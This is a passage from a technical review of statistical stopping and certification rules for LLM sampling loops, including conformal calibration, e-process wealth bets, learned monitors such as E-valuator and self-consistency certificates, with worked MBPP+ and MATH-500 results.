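Later methods do more to allow for questions that the model can't answer. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) criticised an earlier method, TRON, for calibrating as if enough samples would always produce a correct answer. In the paper's test on trivia questions, TRON's sets lacked a correct answer more than 6% of the time for one model, against a limit of 3%.

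The first of *SAFER*'s two stages determines how many answers to sample. For each possible number, it counts the calibration questions for which that many samples contain no correct answer, including those the model never gets right. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method, to convert this count into an upper limit on the true failure rate at 95% confidence. *SAFER* chooses the smallest number of samples for which this limit is at most α. If the full sampling budget isn't enough, it abstains on all questions at that risk level, so it can't use abstention to decline only the hard ones.

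The second stage removes answers about which the model was too uncertain. Its threshold comes from calibration questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, and it limits the chance of removing all the correct answers to β. The combined limit is

α + β − αβ.

With both risk levels at 5%, the combined level is 9.75%. On trivia questions, the five models tested had average failure rates of 7.7–8.9%. Filtering at a β of 10% reduced the average answer set for Llama-3.1-8B from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

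Wang and colleagues state the combined limit with 95% confidence, but the second stage controls its error only on average over calibration sets. For the model with an average failure rate of 8.9%, the reported spread was 1.3 points, so some repetitions probably exceeded 9.75%.

### Dividing the error among turns

Some systems look for new information between attempts. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that search Wikipedia for up to three turns and sample 15 answers in each. Its method, MiCP, stops early if the answers in a turn agree strongly enough, then returns a set of answers from all the turns so far. If it never stops early, it adds the label "Can't Answer" to the set.

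The main danger is stopping early on a question for which no correct answer has appeared. MiCP therefore gives each turn t its own error budget α_t, much as a clinical trial divides its error among looks. Let c_t be the share of the remaining questions that are answerable at turn t, and c the share for which a correct answer appears at any turn. The budgets have to satisfy

(1 − c_0)α_0 + (1 − c_1)α_1 + … ≤ (1 − c)α.

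If no correct answer ever appears for 40% of the questions and α is 10%, the right-hand side is 4%. A search on separate data determines how to divide this 4% among the turns. Giving more to early turns saves computation but leaves less for later turns. The proof assumes the measured shares are exact, though in the experiments they were estimated from only 300 calibration questions.

This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the correct answer if any turn would have produced it, and "Can't Answer" if none would. In tests with three models on five collections of questions, the sets met nearly all the targets between 75% and 95%. The average number of turns fell from 3 to 1.8 in the best case, but didn't fall at all for GPT-4o-mini on one collection. Stopping early made the sets smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons and larger in five.

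These sets can be too large to use. For Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, a collection of questions that require several facts, they contained 43 answers on average. "Can't Answer" can also appear alongside other answers, so if the model can't answer a question, a set with several wrong answers and this label still counts as a success. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit how often the method wrongly stops early, but not how often it shows the user a wrong answer.

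### Returning one output again

The method in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, June 2026) returns to a guarantee for a single output. It limits the expected loss of the response that the system returns, counting abstention as zero loss. If the loss is 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 for an acceptable one, the expected loss is the false acceptance rate per run.

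Their system samples 20 responses and splits each into individual claims. Another model estimates the probability that each claim is correct, assuming that the earlier ones are. The product of these estimates is the response's score. The system discards responses below a threshold τ and picks one of the rest at random, with some chance of abstaining instead. If s is the share of responses that remain, it abstains with probability

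β / (β + (1 − β)s).

β is a fixed weight for abstaining, set to 10% in the experiments. The system therefore abstains 10% of the time if all 20 responses remain, 69% of the time if only one remains, and always if none remain.

A higher threshold doesn't always reduce the risk. If one correct and one wrong response remain, the chance of returning the wrong one is 24%. If a slightly higher threshold removes only the correct response, this chance rises to 31%. The researchers therefore assign each threshold the highest risk found at that threshold or any stricter one. Let H_i(τ) be this risk for calibration prompt i. They choose the lowest threshold for which

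(H_1(τ) + … + H_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 covers the worst case for the new prompt. With 99 calibration prompts and α at 5%, the risks may total at most four. The whole-run threshold also allows four dangerous runs, but here a run can count as partly dangerous.

The finite-sample guarantee requires the deployed system to draw the same number of responses as in calibration and to choose among them in this way. A loop that samples one response at a time until one passes chooses from a slightly different distribution. For such a loop, Emmenegger and colleagues prove only that the limit holds as the number of responses per calibration prompt grows without bound. The whole-run threshold has an exact guarantee even when the system stops early.

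They tested Llama-3.3-70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, and compared their method with one that deletes doubtful claims from a response. Both methods kept errors within the limit. In mathematics, deleting claims often left incomplete solutions once the target for correct responses reached 60%. The new method abstained more often, but the solutions it returned were more likely to be complete. For biographies, a language model acting as judge preferred the texts with claims deleted overall, because it rated refusals poorly.

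Because abstaining counts as correct, the limit doesn't apply to the responses users receive. The biographies the new method returned were slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those from the deletion method.

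## Can evidence be added up over repeated attempts?

The thresholds so far apply to one score at a time, so six programs in a row that pass every visible test count for no more than one. Sequential tests instead combine all the scores in a run into a single measure of evidence, and the system returns an output once that measure is high enough.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald looked for a way to judge a batch of factory goods by testing as few items as possible. In his sequential probability ratio test, an inspector tests items one at a time. After each one, the inspector divides the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other, and stops once this ratio is high or low enough.

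The same test could decide whether a system can solve a task. Suppose candidates pass a check 80% of the time on solvable tasks and 20% of the time on unsolvable ones, independently of each other. The null hypothesis is that the task is unsolvable. The ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. If the system should accept on about a share α of unsolvable tasks at most, and give up on about a share β of solvable ones at most, Wald's limits are

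accept at (1 − β)/α, give up at β/(1 − α).

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105. The system accepts once passes outnumber failures by three (a ratio of 64) and gives up once failures outnumber passes by two (a ratio of 1/16). It wrongly accepts on 1.5% of unsolvable tasks and gives up on 6% of solvable ones. It takes three to five candidates on average to decide. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

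But the designer has to know both distributions at every step and after every possible history. Nobody knows how likely a black-box model is to score 0.9 on its fifth attempt after four particular failures. Cho and Sun therefore use the e-process, a more general form of the same idea.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, explain e-processes with a fictitious gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a bet before each new score arrives. The score then determines the factor by which the wealth grows or shrinks. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth after the next score is at most the present wealth, whatever the bet and whatever has happened so far. Large wealth is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

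The ratio in Wald's test is one such wealth. In the example, the expected factor on an unsolvable task is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 1.

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. None of the bets were favourable, so the expected final wealth can't exceed 1. But if the chance of reaching 1/α were greater than α, the expected final wealth would be greater than α × 1/α = 1. In the example, if the system never gives up, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 64 on an unsolvable task is exactly 1/64.

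This limit holds for runs of any length, so the designer doesn't have to fix the number of looks in advance. Testing every score at a fixed level adds another chance of a false acceptance each time, but here bad scores reduce the gambler's wealth, and later good scores have to make up the loss. The gambler may also change the size of each bet based on earlier scores, but must set it before seeing the score it applies to.

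Wealth can carry over from one candidate to the next only if all the bets are against the same hypothesis. "This program is wrong" is a new hypothesis for each program, but Cho and Sun's null hypothesis, that the task is beyond the system, stays the same throughout the run.

### Cho and Sun's release rule

Cho and Sun first turn each score into a p-value by comparing it with their pool of 170 wrong programs. They then multiply the wealth by a factor f(p) that is larger for smaller p-values. In the main experiment, the wealth values they print correspond to

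f(p) = 0.406 × p^(−0.7), with a maximum of about 4.06.

The constant 0.406 makes the area under the curve between p = 0 and p = 1 equal to 1. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the expected factor is therefore 1, and if p tends to be larger, the expected factor is smaller. The system returns the current program once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a limit of 10%.

| Visible tests passed | p-value | Wealth is multiplied by |
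|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 0.146 | 1.56 |
| 29 of 30 | 0.216 | 1.19 |
| 26 of 30 | 0.298 | 0.95 |
| Fewer than any program in the pool | 1 | 0.41 |

Even if every program passes all the visible tests, it takes four programs to reach the wealth of 5 required at a 20% limit, six to reach the 10 required at a 10% limit, and seven to reach the 20 required at a 5% limit. At the 10% limit, if two of the first ten programs score below the whole pool, a release is impossible within those ten steps, even if the other eight are perfect.

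The pool contains only the highest-scoring 55% of the 309 wrong programs that Cho and Sun collected. Including easy failures would make a high score look rarer than it is among the failures that the system could mistake for correct programs. To choose the cut-off, they calculated p-values for 88 wrong programs from ten other unsolved tasks. If the p-values are valid, at most 20% of them should be 0.20 or lower. The actual share was 42% with all 309 programs in the pool, 22% with the top 65%, and 11% with the top 55%.

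### What the guarantee requires

The rule is valid if, on an unsolvable task, high scores are never more likely than the pool suggests. For every step t and every score s, Cho and Sun require that

P(new score ≥ s, given the run so far) ≤ share of the pool with a score ≥ s.

They call this condition failure-side calibration dominance. It allows the model to revise its work and the scores to change during the run, changes that would violate exchangeability. But it has to hold after every possible history on every unsolvable task, not just on average across tasks. If it does, each bet is fair or unfavourable, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of a release on an unsolvable task to α.

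The error among accepted outputs also depends on the solvable tasks. Let q be the share of wrong programs among those that the system releases on solvable tasks. With π and β as before (the share of unsolvable tasks and the release rate on solvable ones), Cho and Sun prove that

error among accepted outputs ≤ q + (1 − q) × πα / (πα + (1 − π)β).

If 17% of tasks are unsolvable, α is 10%, β is 77% and q is 2%, the error is at most 4.5%. The rule controls α but not q.

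A strict limit on false releases can also leave the system unable to release anything useful. Cho and Sun show that, for any rule based on what the system observes,

P(release on a solvable task) ≤ P(release on an unsolvable task) + TV.

TV is the total variation distance between solvable and unsolvable runs, the largest difference in the probability of the same event between the two kinds of run. If the two kinds look identical, TV is zero, and a system with a 10% limit can release on at most 10% of solvable tasks. To release on 77% of them, it needs a TV of at least 67 percentage points. Better use of the same scores can't remove this requirement, so the designer would need a better verifier or model.

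Cho and Sun also prove a minimum release rate, which applies only if correct programs supply enough evidence on average. In their experiment, releasing by step ten required 11.32 units of evidence on a logarithmic scale, but correct programs supplied an average of 11.23, so the theorem did not guarantee any release rate. The rule still released on most solvable tasks.

### The MBPP+ experiment

In the experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, wrote ten programs for each of 178 held-out exercises. At least one program passed all the hidden tests on 148 of them. The other 30 served as the unsolvable tasks.

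| Rule | Releases on 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on 148 solved tasks | Wrong programs released on solved tasks | Average release step on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated wealth, 20% limit | 1 | 119 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Accumulated wealth, 10% limit | 0 | 114 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Accumulated wealth, 5% limit | 0 | 110 | 1 | 7.2 |
| First p-value of 0.20 or lower | 2 | 147 | 4 | 1.4 |
| First p-value of 0.10 or lower | 0 | 0 | – | – |
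| Two similar high scores in a row | 7 | 138 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Low model uncertainty | 23 | 116 | 14 | 2.0 |

At the 10% limit, Cho and Sun's rule released an answer on 77% of solved tasks and on none of the unsolved ones. The uncertainty rule released answers on about as many solved tasks, but also on 77% of the unsolved ones.

Zero false releases in only 30 unsolved tasks is weak evidence. If the true false-release rate were 9.5%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The result barely supports the 10% limit and can't confirm the 5% limit.

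The most informative comparison is with a rule that accepts the first program whose p-value is 0.20 or lower. Only a perfect score gives such a p-value, so this rule returns the first program that passes all 30 visible tests. It released 149 programs, of which 6 were wrong (4%). Accumulating evidence with a 20% limit released 120 programs, of which 1 was wrong. Accumulation therefore released five fewer wrong programs but also 24 fewer correct ones, and on solved tasks it needed three times as many programs before releasing one.

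The rule also releases fewer programs when the tests grade them less finely. With 20 visible tests instead of 30, the release rate on solved tasks at the 10% limit fell to 65%, and the average release came at step nine. With ten tests, the rule never released anything at that limit.

### Two runs, step by step

Cho and Sun report the wealth for two runs, one in which the rule worked well and one in which the system rightly abstained. The first run is on exercise Mbpp/598, where the task is to write a function that recognises Armstrong numbers, such as 153, which equals 1³ + 5³ + 3³. The first program was wrong and passed 26 of the 30 visible tests. Every later program was correct and passed all 30. The second run is on Mbpp/74, the word-pattern task from the start of this report, where ten wrong programs in a row each passed 29 tests.

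| Step | Wealth, Mbpp/598 | Wealth, Mbpp/74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.30 | 1.66 |
| 7 | 13.6 (released) | 3.28 |
| 10 | 51.6 (had the run continued) | 5.47 |
| 14 | | 10.8 (had the run continued) |

In Mbpp/598, the system drew five more programs after the first correct one before the wealth passed 10. It then released a correct program, although no single p-value would have justified the release at this limit.

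The ten-step budget prevented a false release on Mbpp/74, which Cho and Sun present as a case in which the rule resisted a deceptive score. The wealth grew by a factor of 1.185 at every step and would have passed 10, the level needed for release at the 10% limit, at step 14. At the 20% limit, where a wealth of 5 is enough, this run caused the one false release in the table, at step ten. When Cho and Sun tried larger bets, with an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.7, one unsolved task caused a false release at step nine even at the 10% limit. Mbpp/74 would have reached a wealth of 10 at that same step with the larger bets.

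The dominance condition evidently fails on this task. Of the 170 stored programs, 36 passed at least 29 tests, so the condition allows at most a 21% chance of such a score at each step, whatever came before. At that rate, ten such scores in a row would happen less than once in five million runs. The model was presumably rewriting the same flawed program, so once one version had passed 29 tests, the next was almost certain to do so too. Without a budget, any wrong program that keeps passing 29 or 30 tests will eventually accumulate enough evidence to be released.

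The check that Cho and Sun used to choose the pool couldn't have detected this, because it doesn't account for which run each p-value came from. Ten of the 88 wrong programs in that check had perfect scores. They would do little harm if they came from different runs, but if one run produced all ten, its wealth would reach 85 and the system would release a wrong program even at the 5% limit.

A designer could refuse to bet on a program that behaves like an earlier one, but that rule would probably not have released the correct program in Mbpp/598 either, because the wealth there also came from repetition. Running the same 30 tests on another version of the same program reveals nothing new about whether it is correct. Repetition is good evidence only if models repeat correct programs more consistently than wrong ones. That may often be true, but the dominance condition doesn't express it.

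In a third run, wrong programs contributed to a release on a solvable task. The exercise, Mbpp/643, is to check whether a word contains the letter z anywhere except at its start or end. The model alternated between correct programs with perfect scores and wrong ones that passed 29 tests, and both kinds increased the wealth. The wealth reached 7.5 at step seven with a correct program, 8.9 at step eight with a wrong one and 13.8 at step nine with a correct one. At the 10% limit, the system released the correct program from step nine. At a 12% limit, which requires a wealth of 8.3, it would have released the wrong program from step eight. The guarantee covers only whether the system releases anything, not which program it picks, so the designer could have it return the highest-scoring program of the run instead, which in this case would have been a correct one.

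### When the p-values are slightly wrong

Cho and Sun also calculate how quickly the guarantee weakens if the p-values on unsolvable tasks don't quite follow the assumed distribution. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the true and the assumed distribution at any step, M the largest factor by which one bet can multiply the wealth, and T the number of steps. The chance of a false release is then at most

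α(1 + Mε)^T.

With M at 4.06 and α at 10%, an ε of 1% raises the bound after ten steps from 10% to 15%, an ε of 2% raises it to 22%, and an ε of 5% raises it to 63%. Because the error compounds, longer runs need more accurate p-values. At an ε of 1%, the bound exceeds 100% after 58 steps and is no longer informative.

The bound is useful for small errors that affect every step. It doesn't help with Mbpp/74, where the next p-value was almost certain to be 0.216 and ε was therefore close to 1.

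### Learning the evidence from complete runs

Sadhuka and colleagues use Wald's ratio but learn it from data. After each step of an agent's work, their monitor, E-valuator, estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. In the original version, this ratio measures the evidence against the null hypothesis that the run will succeed.

To estimate the ratio, they train a separate classifier for each step, usually a simple logistic regression. It takes all the scores up to that step and predicts the chance g that the run will succeed. If π₁ is the share of successful runs in the training data, the ratio is

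M = (1 − g)/g × π₁/(1 − π₁).

For example, if 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6, meaning the scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. With the true probabilities, no other e-process would have a higher expected log wealth on failed runs. The classifier can also learn that later scores repeat earlier ones, which Cho and Sun's fixed betting function can't.

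Since the classifier's estimates contain errors, M isn't exactly an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α can fail. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore reserve half of the calibration data and choose the threshold from the highest M that each successful run reached, much like the whole-run maximum in the previous section. With high confidence, at most the permitted share of successful runs ever exceeds this threshold. The guarantee holds however poor the estimated ratios are, although poor ratios make the monitor miss more failures.

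They tested this on six datasets of mathematics problems and questions, with three agents. The calibrated threshold kept false alarms within the limit on all six. The results below are for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several articles, at a limit of 40%.

| Rule | Successful runs wrongly stopped | Failed runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
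| Learned ratio, threshold close to 1/α | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Verifier's score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |

The second row is only just over the limit, but the same rule also broke it on three other datasets.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison, confirms that the calibration is necessary but is less favourable to the learned ratios. It monitored two models as they solved mathematics problems. On the weaker one, Mistral-7B, the 1/α threshold broke the 5% and 10% limits, while the calibrated threshold stayed within them. But a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's raw score detected about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator, and did so earlier. E-valuator detected the most on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, but the simple thresholds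 did better on another set of harmful outputs, with a verifier trained for the purpose. Accumulating evidence seems to help most when individual scores are weak, though these few comparisons can't establish that.

### Turning E-valuator into an acceptance rule

Swapping E-valuator's two hypotheses makes it limit false acceptances instead of false alarms. The null hypothesis is then that the run will fail. The designer inverts the ratio, so that it grows when the scores resemble those of a successful run, and calibrates the threshold on the highest value the ratio reaches in each failed run. The system accepts an output only if the ratio exceeds this threshold, which limits the share of failed runs in which it accepts anything.

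Schirmer and colleagues state that E-valuator can control only the false alarm rate. That is true of the tested version, but Sadhuka and colleagues' proof works in either direction. They didn't test the swapped version.

In a sampling loop, a failed run could be one that produces no acceptable candidate within the budget. The swapped method would then limit the same error as Cho and Sun's rule, but without the dominance condition. A task like Mbpp/74 would be one of the failed calibration runs, and its high maximum would raise the threshold.

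The method needs many labelled runs. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues use, setting the threshold for a 10% limit requires at least 49 null runs. If 17% of runs fail, as in the MBPP+ experiment, the designer needs about 290 runs to find 49 failures, plus a separate set to train the classifiers.

### A separate bet on each candidate

Both rules test a single hypothesis about the whole run, so neither limits how often the system returns a wrong candidate on a solvable task. In *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) test a separate null hypothesis for each candidate, that the candidate is wrong. Their main application is protein design, where a fast program predicts a protein's structure and the slower AlphaFold 3 serves as the ground truth.

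For a new candidate at step t, they collect m wrong candidates from the same step of earlier, labelled runs. A gambler divides one unit of money among these and the new candidate, trying to guess which is the new one from the verifier's scores. A correct guess pays m + 1 times the stake. If L is the estimated likelihood ratio of right to wrong for a candidate's scores, the payoff is

E = (m + 1) × L_new / (L_new + L_1 + … + L_m).

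If the new candidate is wrong, it looks like the others, so the expected payoff is at most 1. If it is right and the verifier is informative, its L stands out and the payoff is large. L can also use the scores of the last few candidates, so earlier attempts still provide context.

But the payoffs aren't multiplied from step to step, because each belongs to a different hypothesis. Hegazy and colleagues instead divide the error limit α among the steps, as clinical trials do. If step t gets a share γ_t of the limit, a single candidate needs a payoff of at least 1/(αγ_t). With α at 10% and equal shares for ten steps, the required payoff is 100. Since the payoff can't exceed m + 1, the designer needs at least 99 labelled wrong candidates for each step. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed division can be too strict and use the labelled runs to loosen it.

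In return, the guarantee covers the false acceptance rate for the whole run, on both solvable and unsolvable tasks. It holds however the model adapts to the verifier within a run, as long as the new run comes from the same source as the labelled ones.

### What each method needs

A test can do without labelled data altogether, but only by testing a different hypothesis. To decide when a model can stop reasoning about a mathematics problem, Lee and colleagues regularly ask it for its current answer and measure how stable that answer has been. The gambler wins when the stability is above its recent average. The null hypothesis is that the stability has no tendency to rise above that average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of stopping if this is true. If the model becomes steadily more settled on a wrong answer, the null hypothesis is false, so returning that answer doesn't count as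 an error.

| Method | Labelled data | Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | None | The designer knows both score distributions | Acceptance on unsolvable tasks |
| Wealth with a failure pool | Wrong candidates | After any history, new failures score no higher than the pool suggests | Acceptance on unsolvable tasks |
| Learned ratio with swapped hypotheses | Complete runs, each marked as successful or failed | New runs resemble the labelled ones | Acceptance in failed runs |
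| Separate bet on each candidate | Complete runs, with every candidate marked | New runs resemble the labelled ones | False acceptance on any task |
| Bets on answer stability | None | The signal has no upward tendency | Stopping without such a tendency, whether the answer is right or wrong |

The failure pool needs the least labelling of the methods that limit wrong answers in practice, because it requires only wrong candidates, not complete runs. But it depends on the condition that is hardest to check. A designer who has some complete unsolved runs can keep Cho and Sun's wealth but replace the 1/α threshold with one calibrated on the highest wealth in each run.

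Suppose the 30 unsolved runs in the MBPP+ experiment had been a calibration set. For a 10% limit, the maximum wealth may exceed the threshold in two of the 30 runs. Only one run, Mbpp/74, reached a wealth of 5, so a threshold of 5 would have been strict enough. At 5, the system released a program on 119 solved tasks after an average of 4.3 programs, compared with 114 tasks and 6.3 programs at the standard threshold of 10. The limit would then assume exchangeable runs instead of dominance, and it would apply only to budgets of up to ten programs.

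## Can agreement among samples decide when to stop?

Most of the methods so far need a verifier's score, and many also need labelled examples. Agreement among a model's own answers is another kind of evidence. If a model attempts a problem ten times and gets 42 nine times, that answer looks more trustworthy than if all ten had been different. Several stopping rules use this agreement, and some come with a guarantee, but they don't guarantee that the answer is right.

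### Voting on the answer

Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples several solutions to a problem, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. The solutions can use different reasoning, because only the final answers count as votes. The system therefore has to detect when two answers are equivalent, such as "42" and "forty-two". This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays.

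*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) shows that if a model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, the chance that a vote among its samples is right approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. If some wrong answer is more common, that chance approaches zero. For example, if a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a vote over 51 samples only 7% of the time.

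*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies this problem on hard science questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites that paper's results on GPQA Diamond, where voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another.

### What agreement can certify

Without labels, a stopping rule can only test claims about how often the model gives each answer. It can certify that a new sample will give a particular answer with probability above one half, or that this answer is more likely than any other. An answer with a probability of 30% meets only the second condition if no other answer exceeds 5%.

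Neither claim implies that the answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, that answer is the majority answer, and a good rule will certify it as such after a few samples.

Samples can often agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of cases with this level of agreement.

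These models are from 2025. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37% to 14% on average.

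The certificates also require independent samples. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that this rules out using answers requested at several points in one chain of reasoning, because they all share the same earlier mistakes. A loop in which the model sees and revises its previous attempts has the same problem.

### When the leading answer changes

Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, first try Wald's test, which compares two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio. After four samples, their system estimates what share of samples the most common answer would have if it were dominant, and what share if it weren't. Each later sample raises the ratio if it matches that answer and lowers it otherwise.

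Wald's guarantee requires both hypotheses to be fixed before the data arrive, but here the data determine which answer the system tests and which shares it compares. If answer B overtakes answer A, the evidence about A is irrelevant to B, so the system discards it and starts again. Each restart adds another chance of error, and nothing limits the total. Singh and Chowdhury also attribute the lost guarantee to checking after every sample, but Wald designed his test to allow this.

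### A separate bet on every answer

The solution, e-RWSC, gives every answer its own e-process, the running measure of evidence from the previous section. When an answer first appears, a gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets that later samples will repeat it. A bet of size λ multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ/2 if the next sample matches and by 1 − λ/2 if it doesn't. If the answer has no majority, none of the bets are favourable, so Ville's inequality applies. The guarantee still holds if the leading answer changes, because each answer keeps its own wealth.

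The number of different answers the model will give isn't known in advance, so the error budget α has to cover an unlimited number of them. The j-th distinct answer to appear gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)) of α, the same series that can divide a budget among an unlimited number of batches. With α at 5%, the first three distinct answers need a wealth of 40, 120 and 240. The chance of ever certifying an answer that lacks a majority is then at most α.

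A reward model helps set the size of the bets. Wealth grows fastest with λ = 4(θ − 1/2), the Kelly bet, but θ is unknown. The system estimates it by combining the share of matching samples so far with a score that weights each vote by its reward and counts as much as four extra samples. If the reward model overrates a rare answer, the gambler bets too much on it and loses money. This can delay certification but can't invalidate it, since the guarantee holds for any bets set in advance. The reward model also affects which solution the user receives, because the system returns the highest-scoring one with the certified answer.

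With the Kelly bet, the logarithm of the wealth grows per sample by an average of

KL(θ, 1/2) = θ log(2θ) + (1 − θ) log(2(1 − θ)).

KL(θ, 1/2) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily samples can distinguish a share of θ from a share of one half. Certification takes about log(1/α)/KL(θ, 1/2) samples, not counting the extra samples needed because the error budget is divided. The next table gives the results for α = 5%.

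| Answer's share of samples | Samples, full error budget | Samples, if the answer appears first | Samples, if it appears third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 80% | 16 | 19 | 28 |
| 60% | 149 | 183 | 272 |
| 55% | 598 | 737 | 1,094 |

These are approximations that become exact only as α approaches zero, and they leave out the extra samples needed to learn θ. The number of samples needed depends far more on the size of the majority than on the error level. In one test with at most 64 samples, relaxing α from 5% to 40% lowered the average number of samples only from 34 to 30.

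### How often certified answers were right

In the main experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-3B answered the 500 MATH-500 problems with up to 512 samples each. Singh and Chowdhury compared e-RWSC with two other certified rules, MMC and CITE, at the same 10% error level. MMC, a 2025 method, follows the leading answer, and CITE certifies the most common answer. ConSol uses Wald's test on the top two answers and has no valid certificate. When a rule doesn't stop early, the system uses all 512 samples and returns an uncertified answer.

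| Method | Problems stopped early | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all problems | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-RWSC | 65% | 94.5% | 78.0% | 196 |
| MMC | not given | 88.9% | 77.4% | 218 |
| CITE | 86% | 83.7% | 77.4% | 125 |
| ConSol | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 12 |
| Vote over all 512 samples | none | – | 77.4% | 512 |

The high accuracy of e-RWSC comes partly from certifying fewer problems. It certified about 326, of which 18 had wrong answers, while CITE certified about 429, of which 70 had wrong answers. Roughly half of the 103 additional problems had correct answers. The additional problems are probably ones where one answer was clearly the most common but had no clear majority.

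If e-RWSC had abstained on the problems it couldn't certify, its false acceptance rate per run would have been 3.6%. This figure comes from one benchmark and one model, and the 10% error level doesn't guarantee it. The 10% refers to certifying an answer that lacks a majority, which never happened at this level, judging by the full 512 samples. The 18 wrong answers therefore seem to be ones that the model gave in a majority of its samples.

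A larger budget also made the certified answers less accurate. The share that were correct fell from 99.2% with at most 24 samples to 94.5% with up to 512. More samples let the system certify narrower majorities, which are more often wrong.

### Certifying the most common answer

Requiring a majority is too strict when a model's wrong answers are scattered. If an answer has a 40% share and hundreds of others have less than 1% each, e-RWSC will almost never certify it. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test the weaker claim that a target answer is more common than any other. The system has to choose the target before the test begins, for example by taking the most common answer from a few preliminary samples and then testing it on new ones.

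Besides the answers seen so far, CITE has to rule out a more common answer that hasn't appeared yet. It divides the error level ε into three equal parts, one for each of these components:

- A gambler bets on the target against the runner-up, and the wealth has to reach 3/ε.
- A second set of bets gives a lower limit on the target's share.
- A formula gives an upper limit on the share of any unseen answer. After t samples, this limit is the smallest u for which (1 − u)^t / u is at most ε/3.

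The system certifies the target once the wealth is high enough and the lower limit on the target's share exceeds the upper limit on any unseen answer's share. With ε at 5%, an unseen answer could have a share of up to 24% after 20 samples and up to 7% after 100.

Ota and colleagues also prove that no valid rule can be much faster in general. Let p be the target's share, at most one half, and δ its lead over the runner-up. For any rule that eventually certifies every such target, there are cases in which the expected number of samples is at least

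c × log(1/ε) × (p/δ² + 1/p),

where c is a fixed constant. The first term is the cost of beating the runner-up, and the second is the cost of ruling out unseen answers. For a target with a 40% share, the terms are 40 and 2.5 if the runner-up has 30%, but 2.6 and 2.5 if it has 1%. A close runner-up is therefore the main obstacle. The bound shows how the cost grows but doesn't give an actual number of samples, because c isn't specified. CITE's own running time matches the bound up to logarithmic factors unless the target's share is very small.

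In experiments, CITE's advantage over MMC was greatest when answers were scattered. On a set of science-olympiad problems where one model gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as many targets as MMC with up to 1,024 samples. On emergency-room decisions, where Qwen3-30B nearly always repeated its answer, CITE certified at least 98% of targets after an average of about 12 samples. It needed so few because the model was consistent about these patients, which doesn't mean the model was right.

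### The certified rule that never stopped

Mouzouni reached a more pessimistic conclusion about certified stopping. His rule compares the shares of the two leading answers after k samples and stops once the gap exceeds

3 × √(log(2k(k + 1)/δ) / (2k)),

where δ is now the permitted error. At 5%, this is above 1 until the 53rd sample, so the rule can't stop earlier even if every sample agrees. With the limit of 20 samples that he used, it never stopped at all. He also tried a looser rule without a certificate. It used about ten samples per question, half of the maximum but no fewer than the fixed ten in his main experiments.

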